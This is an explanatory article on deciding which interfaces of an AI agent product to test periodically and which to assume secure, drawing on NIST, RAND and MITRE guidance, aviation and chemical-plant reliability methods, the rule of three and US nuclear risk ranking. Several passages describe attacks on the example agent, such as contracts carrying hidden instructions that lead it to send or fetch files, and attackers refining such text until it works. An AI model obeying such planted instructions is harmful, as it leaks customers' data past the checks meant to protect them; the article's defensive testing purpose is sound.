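# Which AI System Interfaces to Test Regularly and Which to Assume Secure

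## Interfaces, boundaries and the assumption of security

Security testing of an AI system means trying to break the safeguards on its data, commands and access. A system in business use consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it, such as pages where people type, stores that hold files, programs that carry out the model's commands, and links to email and the internet. Wherever two of these parts meet, something can get through that shouldn't. Most organisations have too many such places to test all of them constantly, so they test some on a schedule and assume the rest are secure. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation, car-making and chemical processing have faced the same choice for decades and have developed methods for making it. AI systems have the added problem of attackers, who may look for the places that nobody tests.

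An *interface* is a point where data, commands or access pass between two parts of a system, or between the system and the outside. The glossary of NIST, the US federal standards institute, gives a similar definition: a "common boundary between independent systems or modules where interactions take place". That wording combines two ideas, and it helps to reserve the word *boundary* for a rule about which data, commands or access must not pass, such as "no customer sees another customer's files". One or more interfaces enforce that rule or fail to. NIST's *controlled interface* is an interface with mechanisms that enforce policy and control the flow of information.

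A *component* is any part of a system that does its own job, such as a program, a server or the model itself. *Interface Management*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes how components fail to work together when separate teams build them without managing the points where they join. Security failures are harder to notice, because the components can work well together while each team believes the other does the checking.

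### The example company

Take a company that sells an AI agent, meaning a model that can act through software as well as answer questions. Customers upload contracts, invoices and spreadsheets. The agent reads them, writes short programs to analyse them, runs those programs and can email the results. The company lists these interfaces:

| Interface | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| Chat page | Questions and files from a customer's staff; answers from the agent |
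| Developer API (commands that one program offers to another) | The same requests and answers, to and from a customer's own software |
| Batch API | Thousands of requests in one file, which the agent works through overnight with nobody watching |
| Document store | Customers' files, in from the customer and out to the agent |
| Email connector with an approval check | Messages that the agent drafts, once a person on the customer's staff approves them |
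| Code sandbox (an isolated computer environment) | The agent's programs going in, their results coming out |
| Outbound network filter | Connections from the sandbox to a short list of internet addresses |
| Package service | Software components, from an internal server to the programs that need them |
| Administration console | Engineers' commands: settings, access rights, safeguards on or off |
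| Logs | Records of what the other parts did, to engineers and auditors |

The company wants four boundaries to hold. One customer's files must not reach another customer. No email may leave without a person's approval. Code in the sandbox must not reach the open internet, and only the company's engineers may change settings.

Interfaces and boundaries don't correspond one to one. The package service keeps its own internet connection to fetch new components, so it sits on the boundary between the sandbox and the internet. It also stores those components and serves the same copies to every customer's sandbox. If code in one sandbox could alter a stored copy, other customers would receive the altered version. If the company's engineers fetch components from the same server, it also sits on the boundary between customers' code and the company's own machines. A tester who tries to open a forbidden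 connection from the sandbox and sees the network filter block it learns nothing about the package service, even though the boundary with the internet depends on both.

### Testing, audit, scanning and monitoring

The approval check on the email connector is simple. The agent drafts a message, the connector holds it, the chat page shows it to someone on the customer's staff, and the connector sends it when that person clicks. Testing, audit, vulnerability scanning and monitoring would each reveal something different about this check.

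A *test* tries to make the check fail, or at least exercises it to see what happens. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes testing as comparing actual with expected behaviour under specified conditions. A tester might upload a contract with hidden text that instructs the agent to send a copy elsewhere, or get approval for a message and swap the attachment before the connector sends it. The second attack exploits what Wagner, in his Berkeley lecture notes *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, calls a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the changed version. The test shows whether the check withstands the attempts the tester thought of, on the version running that day.

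An *audit* examines records, settings and procedures against a stated requirement. NIST's glossary definition also requires the review to be independent. An auditor would compare the log of sent messages with the log of approvals, look up who has the right to approve, and find out whether anybody has switched the check off for a favoured customer. This can uncover past misuse that no test today would show, but not a way round the check that nobody has used yet or that leaves no record.

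A *vulnerability scan* runs an automated tool that looks for known weaknesses. NIST's guide classes scanning as a technique for finding potential vulnerabilities, and leaves it to other techniques, such as penetration testing (a simulated attack), to establish whether they are real. A scanner might report that the connector uses an outdated mail library. It would probably miss the swapped attachment, because the company wrote that logic itself and no catalogue of known flaws lists it. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, from the US policy research institute RAND, attributes many weaknesses of generative AI to basic properties of the data, the model's architecture and its training objectives, and says that patches only partly fix them. An agent's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a contract looks like a weakness of this sort, so there is no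 missing patch for a scanner to find.

*Monitoring* watches the system in use. It could raise an alarm when a message goes out with no matching approval, or when one customer's agent sends four hundred messages at once, but by then the first message has left. Monitoring also reveals almost nothing about the approval check when nobody is trying to bypass it. Attackers can target the monitoring too. In its guide to cybersecurity risk in AI systems, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) warns of queries and inputs that drive up the cost of monitoring.

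NIST recommends combining techniques because none gives a full picture alone. It is sensible to test the approval check for ways around it and also audit it for signs that somebody has already found one.

### What "assumed secure" means

An interface is *assumed secure* when an organisation relies on it without a current test showing that it holds. The term describes the organisation's evidence, so the interface may still be sound. A clean audit may make the assumption more reasonable, but it doesn't replace the test. An interface can also become assumed secure without anyone deciding that it should. If the company tested the approval check in January and rewrote the connector in March, it has assumed the check secure since March.

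Wagner distinguishes a trusted component, which can violate the security goal if it misbehaves, from a trustworthy one, which people have good reason to rely on. Every interface assumed secure is trusted, but nobody has recently checked whether it is trustworthy.

Some of these assumptions are deliberate. DoD officials may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but they have to document and justify the decision. In draft guidance on securing predictive AI, NIST (2026) explicitly assumes that the organisation already has a standard set of moderate-level controls in place, and encourages other ways of deciding which controls to take for granted. When an assumption is written down, someone can be made responsible for it and colleagues can challenge it, though this doesn't settle what would count as a good reason for it.

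Organisations make other assumptions without noticing. In Wagner's example, an organisation that installs a firewall to control connections from outside assumes that all of those connections pass through it. The organisation therefore also relies on the physical layout of its network, its routing settings and its control over every other access point. The example company did much the same with its outbound filter. An engineer chose to rely on the filter, but the boundary depends just as much on the package service's separate line to the internet, which nobody chose to rely on.

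### The interface inventory

When its inventory is incomplete, a company assumes that every missing interface is secure without noticing that it has done so. Suppose the company lists ten interfaces, tests six this quarter and signs a written reason for not testing the other four. The list omits a debugging connection into the sandbox that an engineer opened last spring and forgot about. Nobody ranks the connection, tests it or signs a reason for leaving it untested, yet the company still relies on nothing bad coming through it. The quarterly figures would still be 60% tested and 40% assumed secure if the list omitted thirty such connections.

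Published lists can help the company find paths missing from its table. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), a framework from the American non-profit MITRE, divides an AI system into its environment, platform, model and data, and warns that assessors used to ordinary IT may miss threats specific to AI. Reviewing the data reveals a missing path from the logs to the model, which exists if the company tunes its model on old conversations. *SAFE-AI* advises that once a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information and that someone may be able to extract it. One customer's data could then reach another through the model, even with no network connection between the two.

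RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* offers a second list to check against. It covers document inputs, code execution, access rights, hosting, the handling of outputs, and "glue code", the programs that chain the model's steps together and connect it to its tools. RAND says most real-world failures occur in the glue code, but gives no figures. The company's table has no line for glue code either.

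The DoD requires a written agreement for every connection between an AI system and systems outside its authorised boundary, which produces part of an inventory. Even a good inventory goes out of date, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* treats identifying boundaries as work that recurs as a system moves from design to operation. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication, that a complete inventory of an organisation's equipment and software may not be possible. They suggest building the ability to identify and assess newly discovered assets quickly, and they single out "shadow IT", which an organisation owns but doesn't manage like the rest.

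### The trusted computing base

Only some of the parts on the list matter for any one security goal. Wagner defines the *trusted computing base* as the portion of a system that must operate correctly for the goal to hold. It must be large enough that the goal holds even if every part outside it misbehaves.

If the goal is that no email leaves without a person's approval, the base includes the approval check, the credentials for the mail account, the chat page where the person reads and approves the draft, the administration console from which an engineer can switch the check off, and the operating systems underneath. It also includes the network filter and the package service, because they stop other parts from sending mail by their own route. The document store is part of the base only if the connector fetches an approved attachment again when it sends the email, instead of keeping its own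 copy.

The model can also stay outside the boundary, because however strangely it behaves, the message isn't sent until a person clicks to approve it. But if the person approves the message after reading only a summary written by the model, the goal depends on the accuracy of that summary, and the model must be included within the boundary.

A small trusted computing base is easier to check. Wagner cites an industry rate of 1–5 defects per thousand lines of code, which means 1–5 defects in a base of 1,000 lines and 100–500 in a base of 100,000. He gives the example of a government email archive from which nobody may delete anything. If every official's computer keeps the copies, the base includes all those machines and their administrators. If a printer in a locked room instead puts each message on a roll of paper, and a ratchet lets the roll turn only one way, the base includes only the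 ratchet and the security of the room. A design change can therefore remove parts from the list of things to test before anyone ranks them.

### Zero trust

Zero trust limits how much an organisation assumes to be secure. Rose and colleagues contrast it with the older practice of guarding the edge of a network and trusting whatever is inside. They compare that practice to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. They call such a space an implicit trust zone, and zero trust aims to make it as small as possible. The organisation acts as though an attacker were already on its network. It doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside, and it grants each request only the access the task needs. A policy engine decides whether to grant access, a policy administrator carries out the decision, and enforcement points open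 or close the connection.

Suppose each of the company's ten interfaces runs on its own machine, and any machine may connect to any other. The company then assumes good behaviour in all 45 pairs of machines. With an enforcement point in front of each machine, it relies instead on the ten enforcement points, the policy engine, the policy administrator, and the rules and credentials they use. The company has far fewer things to trust, but one wrong rule in the policy engine could now allow access to every machine. Rose and colleagues call the engine and the administrator the key components of the whole enterprise, and want every change to their configuration logged and open to audit.

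Rose and colleagues write that the aim is to reduce uncertainties, which "cannot be eliminated". An attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. An attacker who can interact with a software agent might also trick it into acting on the attacker's behalf. Rose and colleagues had in mind agents that manage network security, but the example company's agent can be tricked in the same way. If hidden text in a contract leads it to fetch a file, the policy engine approves the request because it comes from the right agent, working for the right customer.

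Zero trust does make gaps in the inventory easier to notice. The policy engine refuses requests it has too little information about, so forgotten equipment tends to stop working and somebody complains. This helps only where traffic passes an enforcement point, though. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and old perimeters indefinitely, and the forgotten debugging connection may well be in the part that still relies on the old perimeters.

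The company will therefore always rely on some interfaces that it hasn't recently tested. US federal agencies have long been in the same position. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which NIST quotes, required them to test periodically "with a frequency depending on risk, but no less than annually". An organisation must still decide which interfaces to test, what a test of the developer API shows about the batch API, which does much the same job, and how long it can rely on a result before testing again.

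## Why a safeguard can fail unnoticed and what periodic testing achieves

A test result goes out of date because a safeguard can stop working without anybody noticing. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, which describes how airlines deal with this problem, Nowlan and Heap (1978) call a function hidden if the crew would see no sign of its failure during their normal duties. An engine's fire detector runs all the time but gives a signal only when there is a fire, so the rest of the time the crew can't tell a broken detector from a working one. A fire extinguisher does nothing until the crew needs it, and only then do they find out whether it works. A *hidden failure* is one that nobody notices until the safeguard is needed or tested.

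The example company has both kinds. Its alarm for emails sent without a matching approval is like the fire detector, and the console command that cuts off a stolen password is like the extinguisher. The outbound network filter can also fail unnoticed. If an engineer's change leaves it open to every internet address, the agent's permitted connections still work and no customer complains.

A hidden failure does no harm by itself, but it removes the protection against a second failure. Nowlan and Heap give the example of two parts that each fail on one flight in 100. If both work at take-off, the chance that both fail during the flight is about 1 in 10,000, but if one has already failed unnoticed, the chance of losing the other is 1 in 100. The company's alarm is meant to catch failures of the approval check. If the alarm has been broken since spring when the check fails, the first unapproved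 email will be sent without setting it off.

Their remedy is a scheduled inspection to find failures that have already happened. They reserve it for parts that no other maintenance task would protect, and they note that instruments can often make a hidden function evident. For example, the company could run a small program in the sandbox that tries to connect to one forbidden address every minute and raises an alarm if it succeeds. This would detect a wide-open filter within a minute, but it would not test other addresses or other routes out of the sandbox.

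### The argument for periodic testing

Chemical plants use sensors, control logic and valves to shut a process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. The international standards for such systems are IEC 61508 and, for the process industry, IEC 61511. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains why these systems need repeated tests. Their built-in diagnostics miss some dangerous failures, and the longer a system runs, the more likely it is that one of these has occurred. A *proof test* is a periodic test meant to reveal such failures so that someone can repair them.

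The argument has four premises:

1. Real demands on the safeguard are rare, so ordinary operation doesn't show whether it works.
2. The safeguard can stop working silently.
3. A test would reveal that it has stopped.
4. Someone would then repair it.

All four conditions are necessary. If the plant closed its emergency valve every day in normal operation, the operators would soon notice if it stuck. If the valve couldn't fail silently, one good test would be enough for its whole life. And a test that misses the fault, or a report that nobody acts on, costs money without making the plant safer.

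### The share of time a safeguard spends failed

Let λ be the yearly rate at which the safeguard fails silently and T the time between tests, in years. Assume that each test finds every failure and that repair follows at once, so the safeguard works at the start of each interval. As long as λT is small, the chance of a failure during one interval is about λT. The failure is about equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the safeguard then stays out of action for half the interval on average, or T/2. The expected time out of action per interval is therefore λT × T/2. Dividing by T gives the share of time the safeguard spends failed:

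λT/2

If a safeguard fails about once in ten years (λ = 0.1 per year) and is tested annually (T = 1 year), each failure lasts six months on average, so the safeguard is down about 5% of the time. Testing twice a year halves this to 2.5%. The approximation λT/2 is close to the exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which gives 4.8% for annual tests. The approximation becomes inaccurate when λT is large. For a safeguard that goes 20 years without a test, it gives 100%, while the exact expression gives 57%.

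In a similar example, Nowlan and Heap expect a hidden function to fail 0.5 times per 1,000 operating hours and propose inspecting it every 500 hours. It then has a 78% chance of lasting from one inspection to the next. They average this with the 100% just after an inspection and conclude that the function will be available 89% of the time. They say 95% is a common goal when the combined failure wouldn't endanger safety. Meeting that goal here would mean inspecting about every 200 hours. Airlines test some fire-warning systems before every flight.

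The share λT/2 is also the chance that the safeguard will not work when needed, if the need arises at a random moment. Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand. The assumption of a random moment is reasonable for aircraft engine fires, because their causes are unrelated to the state of the extinguisher.

### Faults that the test misses

According to *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, teaching material by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the simple formula assumes that test conditions match those of a real demand, that the test reveals every dangerous hidden failure and causes no new ones, and that repair leaves the equipment as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes realistic enough.

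The main example is a shutdown valve on a pipeline. Closing it completely often means stopping the plant, so operators may move it only 15% or 20% of the way. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close fully. Even a test that confirms full movement is only about 70% effective, according to Valve Magazine (2017), and possibly much less where the valve must also shut tightly. HSE gives further reasons why tests miss faults. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it, and testing some other parts would expose workers to toxic material or dangerous pressure.

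When the example company tries one forbidden address from the sandbox, the test is only partial, like moving the valve part of the way. If the filter blocks that address, the company knows the filter is switched on but has little evidence that it blocks every other forbidden address. The company also can't use real customers' files to test for leaks between customers. It would test a copy of the system with invented customers, and the copy's access rights may differ from those on the live system.

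*Test coverage* is the share of a safeguard's possible faults that a given test would reveal. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate it from failure rates, so common faults count for more than rare ones. The faults that a test misses stay in place until something more thorough happens, such as a complete overhaul. If C is the coverage and L the time between overhauls, the share of time spent failed becomes:

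CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

Keep λ at 0.1 and suppose that the company replaces the whole safeguard every ten years:

| Coverage | Tests per year | Share due to faults the test reveals | Share due to faults it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 80% | 1 | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% | 2 | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75% | 2.5% | about 7% |

(Without the shortcut, the last three totals are 12.9%, 11.2% and 6.9%.)

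At 80% coverage, the test misses one fault in five, and those faults account for 10 of the 14 percentage points. A missed fault lasts five years on average, while one the annual test finds lasts six months. Testing twice as often cuts the six months to three but doesn't change the five years, so even hourly tests would leave the safeguard failed 10% of the time. Raising coverage to 95% would let the annual test find three quarters of the faults it now misses, each about four and a half years sooner.

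Nowlan and Heap write that failure-finding inspections are always effective if the interval is short enough. That is true only of faults the inspection can reveal. At 80% coverage, with the other values unchanged, no interval would reach their 95% goal. A company that has been running the same test every quarter would in this case gain more from a different test than from running the old one monthly. (How often a test is worth its cost is a separate calculation.)

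Coverage is hard to know. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate it from the ways a valve can fail. For each one, they multiply its share of all failures by the chance that the test would reveal it, and add up the results. The shares come from handbooks of recorded equipment failures. The example company has no such record for its network filter, so its coverage figure would be a guess.

### What changes when someone attacks

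Each premise of the argument needs another look once the danger is a person and no longer an engine fire.

The approval check rarely faces an attack. It handles hundreds of legitimate emails a day, but none of them has its attachment swapped after approval, so everyday use shows almost nothing about whether the check would stop an attack. Even an attack may not expose a fault. An engine fire reveals that the extinguisher was empty, but a thief who copies a customer's files may leave no sign, so a fault that tests miss can stay hidden even after the theft.

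Silent failure means something different in software, which doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that software faults are there from the beginning. For the network filter, λ therefore counts the times an engineer loosens a rule, an update resets a setting, or somebody discovers a new way through. Loosened rules and reset settings fit the formula fairly well, because they happen occasionally and the next test can catch them.

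The formula assumes that the safeguard worked at the start, so it doesn't apply to a flaw that was in the filter from its first day. A filter with such a flaw has been in a failed state 100% of the time, and a test that missed the flaw will keep missing it when repeated.

λ also rises as attackers improve and find new methods. If it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the company has to test twice as often to stay at 5%. The extra testing helps against new methods only if someone adds them to the test.

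Attackers also choose their moment, so λT/2 no longer gives the chance that an attack meets a failed safeguard. Suppose a filter fails at a rate of 0.1 a year and the company tests it perfectly once a year. A demand at a random moment has a 5% chance of finding the filter failed. But the chance that the filter fails at least once in ten years is 63%, and an attacker who tries it every day will find the failure within a day. Monthly tests would reduce the 5% to 0.4% but would not change the 63%. They would shorten the average time the filter stays failed from six months to two weeks, which is still long enough to copy a file.

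Attackers affect the coverage figure most. Coverage of 80% means that the test reveals 80% of faults when they arise in their usual proportions. Attackers don't follow those proportions, and one who knows or guesses the test plan will look among the 20% of faults it misses. Effective coverage against that attacker could be close to zero. At the example company, such an attacker would probably skip the tested network filter and start with the package service.

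Repair is less certain too. Engineers can probably stop the email connector from accepting a swapped attachment, but they may only reduce the agent's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a contract. RAND says that patches only partly fix many weaknesses in generative AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also warn that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They see running the repaired program for a long time without a failure as the only way to become confident in a fix to a safety-critical system.

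In security, periodic testing still catches safeguards that have broken by accident or through a careless change. An attacker needs no skill to get past a filter that is switched off. But the 5% and 14% figures describe accidents, so a company would be wrong to quote them as its chance of being broken into.

### The rule of three

Tests of AI models often consist of hundreds of separate attempts. When none of them produces a failure, testers may be tempted to estimate a failure rate from that result, as medical researchers do when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect.

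If n independent trials each have the same probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the exact limit, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is approximately 3/n for more than about 30 trials. This approximation is the *rule of three*, which first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

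Suppose the company collects several thousand contracts with hidden instructions, draws 300 at random and feeds them to the agent, which obeys none. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3/300, or 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that, before relying on a count of zero, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the company's testers checked only whether the agent sent emails, and it responded to one contract by altering a file in the document store, they would have wrongly counted that test as a pass.

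Even with careful observation, the 1% applies only to contracts drawn from the same collection in the same way. An attacker writes a contract to fool the agent, sees what the agent does with it, and changes the wording until it works. Perhaps only a tiny share of all possible contracts would fool the agent, but once the attacker has found one, its chance of success on the next upload may be close to 100%, and the 300 trials don't rule this out.

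Repetition also helps attackers, even unskilled ones. If the agent obeys one contract in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 random trials will find no failures. An attacker who submits 3,000 random contracts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the company's batch API accepts thousands of requests in one file.

The rule is still useful in security for bounding the rate at which the agent mishandles ordinary customers' contracts that happen to contain odd text. It also gives some information about attackers who copy published tricks, if the company's collection contains those tricks in roughly the proportions attackers use them. But it can't limit how often an attacker succeeds when they can choose the trial.

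### How much a clean record can prove

Even without attackers, a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to expect. Butler and Finelli consider software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would need an average of 1.14 million years to observe a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. The systems Butler and Finelli discuss are so expensive that testers rarely get more than ten copies. The calculation assumes a constant probability of failure. If that probability varies over time, they say, the system needs even more testing.

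Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run for some time without failing. If the observer has no earlier knowledge of the program and sees it run for t hours without a failure, they should give it a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next 9,000 is only 10%. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure or have very strong evidence from another source.

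They doubt that such evidence exists. A good development method is the obvious candidate, but even if a method has succeeded in five projects out of five, an observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of success in the sixth at 6/7, or 86%. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 7 of the safety standard IEC 61508 includes a similar concession that demonstrating ultra-high reliability through probabilistic testing is very difficult.

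Engineers also can't easily avoid the problem by adding more safeguards, because the safeguards may not fail independently. Nowlan and Heap's figure of one flight in 10,000 came from multiplying two chances of one in 100, which is correct only if the two parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider two separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs fail independently, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the programs are independent. When Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The company's approval check and its alarm are even less likely to fail independently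 under attack, since someone who gets into the administration console can turn off both.

The example company doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and a modest goal takes a manageable amount of testing. Three hundred trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of at most 1%. The company will have more difficulty meeting another condition in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, which is that predictions from testing hold only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. They add that there was no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An attacker is in effect a new environment that changes in response to the safeguards.

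In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Such faults hardly matter to an airline, and random testing would almost never find them. But an attacker who learns of one and can control the program's inputs may be able to trigger it the same day.

### What a clean security test does establish

Suppose two testers spend two weeks trying to get an unapproved email past the company's connector and fail. They have shown that their attempts didn't work on that version, with those settings and that level of access. If they recorded the attempts, the company also knows that certain faults, such as the swapped attachment, were absent on that date. This is useful because attackers try known methods first, and many safeguards fail for simple reasons, such as a forgotten setting.

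A clean result is useful evidence only if the test could have failed. The company can check this by weakening a test copy of the connector, for instance so that it accepts a changed attachment, and seeing whether the testers notice. If they miss the planted fault, their clean result on the live connector is weak evidence that it has no faults of that kind. If they find it, the company has reason to trust the result for that kind of fault, but not for attack methods that neither it nor the testers thought of.

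Because the two weeks of effort failed, an attacker with the same skill, information and access would probably need longer than a few days to break in. The failure is weaker evidence about an attacker who has six months or a better model to generate attempts, and it can't be converted into a yearly probability of a break-in.

So the company should record what the testers tried, for how long, with what access and on which version, as well as what they did not test. It should leave out any percentage calculated by treating attackers as random. "No unapproved email in two weeks of attempts through the chat page" is a fair summary of the result. "The email connector is secure" would be too broad, because the batch API reaches the same connector and nobody tested it.

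## How nuclear plants decide which parts need special testing

Since 2004, a federal rule has let US nuclear plants use risk estimates to decide which pumps, valves, pipes and instruments need the strictest testing. Before that, the decision depended on a fixed set of accidents, which regulators had chosen decades earlier without data from operating plants. Any part needed to withstand those accidents was *safety-related*, however unlikely the accident. By 2005, US plants had operated for more than 2,700 reactor-years, according to the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which the industry's trade association, NEI, wrote for the new rule. Risk estimates using that experience showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affects safety, while some equipment outside the category matters a good deal.

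The rule, 10 CFR 50.69, keeps the old category and adds a second question about what each part does. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, a function is *safety-significant* if losing it could seriously affect risk, safety margin or defence in depth. (Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't cause an accident.) Combining the two questions gives four risk-informed safety classes, or RISC:

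| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1 | RISC-2 |
| **Low safety significance** | RISC-3 | RISC-4 |

A plant can choose whether to use the rule, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must first approve its ranking method. Parts in RISC-1 and RISC-2 keep all their existing requirements. The plant must also monitor these parts and check that its testing and maintenance support the performance assumed in the ranking. The savings come mainly from RISC-3, the safety-related parts that turn out to matter little for safety.

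### What a RISC-3 part loses and what it must still meet

| Subject | Requirement lifted | Requirement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Prescribed in-service tests; leak tests of certain small or low-risk valves and openings | Periodic inspection and testing, designed by the plant |
| Harsh conditions and earthquakes | Prescribed qualification tests and methods | Reasonable confidence that the part would work in those conditions throughout its life |
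| Quality | The federal quality-assurance programme for nuclear plants | Timely repair; for significant faults, finding the cause and preventing a repeat |
| Failure records | Several kinds of report to the NRC | Checking whether the part has become less reliable than the ranking assumed |

The plant may not remove a RISC-3 part or change what the part must be able to do. It can, for example, buy an ordinary industrial valve and choose how to test it, but must still test it. So a safety-related part isn't *assumed secure* just because it ranks low. The rule adds no such requirements for RISC-4 parts, which never had to meet the full set of requirements for safety-related parts.

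### Ranking a whole system

A plant can choose which systems to rank, but it must rank every part of each system it chooses. NEI explains that functions belong mostly to systems, so someone looking at a single valve could overlook one of its functions. Engineers list all of the system's functions and link each part to at least one. A part that serves several functions gets the highest rank of any of them.

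Some parts also belong to more than one system. A pipe in a ventilation cooler may count as ventilation equipment, but its water comes from the cooling-water system. If the pipe looks unimportant for ventilation, the plant must leave it unranked and keep its existing tests until it has also ranked the cooling-water system. Ranking whole systems also makes it harder for a plant to consider only the parts with the most expensive tests.

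If a function is significant, every part that supports it starts out ranked as significant. Engineers may later lower the rank of a part whose failure wouldn't stop the function, such as a valve locked open, but they must justify each change to the expert panel.

### The risk model

To rank their parts, nuclear plants start with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model of how accidents could happen and how often. Analysts take an event such as a burst pipe, trace the equipment failures and operator errors that could follow, and add up the yearly frequencies of the combinations that damage the reactor core. They also add up the frequencies of large, early releases of radioactive material.

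Each plant needs a peer-reviewed model of accidents that begin inside the plant while the reactor is at full power. For fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and periods when the reactor is shut down, it can use either a model or a simpler screening method. Screening tends to rank more parts significant because it ignores probabilities. For example, a risk model might rank a barrier against tornado debris low if tornadoes are rare at the site, but screening would rank it significant regardless.

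Plants calculate each part's importance separately for each hazard because an overcautious estimate for one hazard could make parts that matter for other hazards look unimportant. Suppose accidents involving a certain pump contribute 0.06 to a total of 10 core-damage accidents per million years, or 0.6%. If an overcautious flooding analysis adds 10 to the total, the pump's share falls to 0.3%, although nothing about the pump has changed.

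### The two importance measures

Let R be the current estimated frequency of core damage, R₀ the frequency if the part never failed, and R₁ the frequency if the part were certain to fail.

*Fussell-Vesely importance* = (R − R₀) / R

*Risk achievement worth* = R₁ / R

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of current risk that comes from accident scenarios in which the part fails. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would grow if the part didn't work at all. The plant calculates both measures for core damage and for large early releases of radioactive material.

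Both measures are necessary because a part may contribute little to risk only because it rarely fails. Suppose R is 10 per million years, and a valve that fails once in 1,000 demands contributes 0.02 to that total, giving it a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.002. If the valve were certain to fail, its contribution would be 1,000 times larger, or 20, and the total would be about 30. Its risk achievement worth is therefore about 3. A pump that fails once in 20 demands and accounts for 2% of the risk has a higher Fussell-Vesely importance, 0.02, but a lower risk achievement worth, about 1.4, because it already fails so often that losing it altogether would add only 38% to the risk.

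A part is a candidate for the significant class if it exceeds any one of these thresholds:

- Its Fussell-Vesely importance, added up over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005.
- Its highest risk achievement worth for a failure of that part alone is above 2.
- The highest risk achievement worth for a common-cause failure that includes it is above 20.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several parts fail for the same reason, such as a maintenance mistake repeated on each of them. NEI sets a higher threshold for these failures because losing two or more parts at once raises risk more than losing one.

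### The valve example

NEI illustrates the thresholds with three valves, A, B and C, and gives these figures for valve A:

| Failure | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| A fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 |
| A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 |
| A, B and C all fail to open for a shared reason | 0.004 | 54 |
| A and B fail to open for a shared reason | 0.0007 | 5.6 |
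| A and C fail to open for a shared reason | 0.0006 | 4.9 |

The Fussell-Vesely figures add up to 0.01082, more than twice the threshold, and nearly half of that comes from the three shared failures. The highest risk achievement worth for valve A alone is 1.7, below the threshold of 2, probably because B and C can do the job without it. But losing all three would multiply the risk by 54, far above the threshold of 20 for shared failures, so all three valves are candidates for the significant class.

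An engineer who considered the valves one at a time might have called each dispensable because the other two were there. The separate threshold for common-cause failures prevents this mistake. The four rows in which valves fail to open account for about two thirds of valve A's importance, so the plant should test that the valve opens as well as that it stays closed.

If a part falls below all three thresholds, engineers change the model's assumptions and recalculate. They raise all human error rates to the top of their plausible range, then lower them to the bottom, and do the same with common-cause failure rates. They also run the model as if no equipment were ever out for maintenance. Because both measures are ratios, a wrong assumption about operators can make a valve look less important than it is.

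### The defence-in-depth check

A safety-related part that ranks low in the risk model must also pass a check that depends much less on the model's probabilities. Engineers imagine the plant without the part and without any identical low-ranked parts that back it up in the same system. They then count the remaining *trains*, which are complete sets of equipment that can each do the job.

| Expected frequency of the event | Example | Backup that must remain |
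|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Sudden reactor shutdown | Three different trains, or two systems with internal backups |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Relief valve stuck open | One train plus one system with internal backups |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Loss of one safety-related direct-current supply | Two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large break in the reactor's cooling pipes | One automatic system with internal backups |

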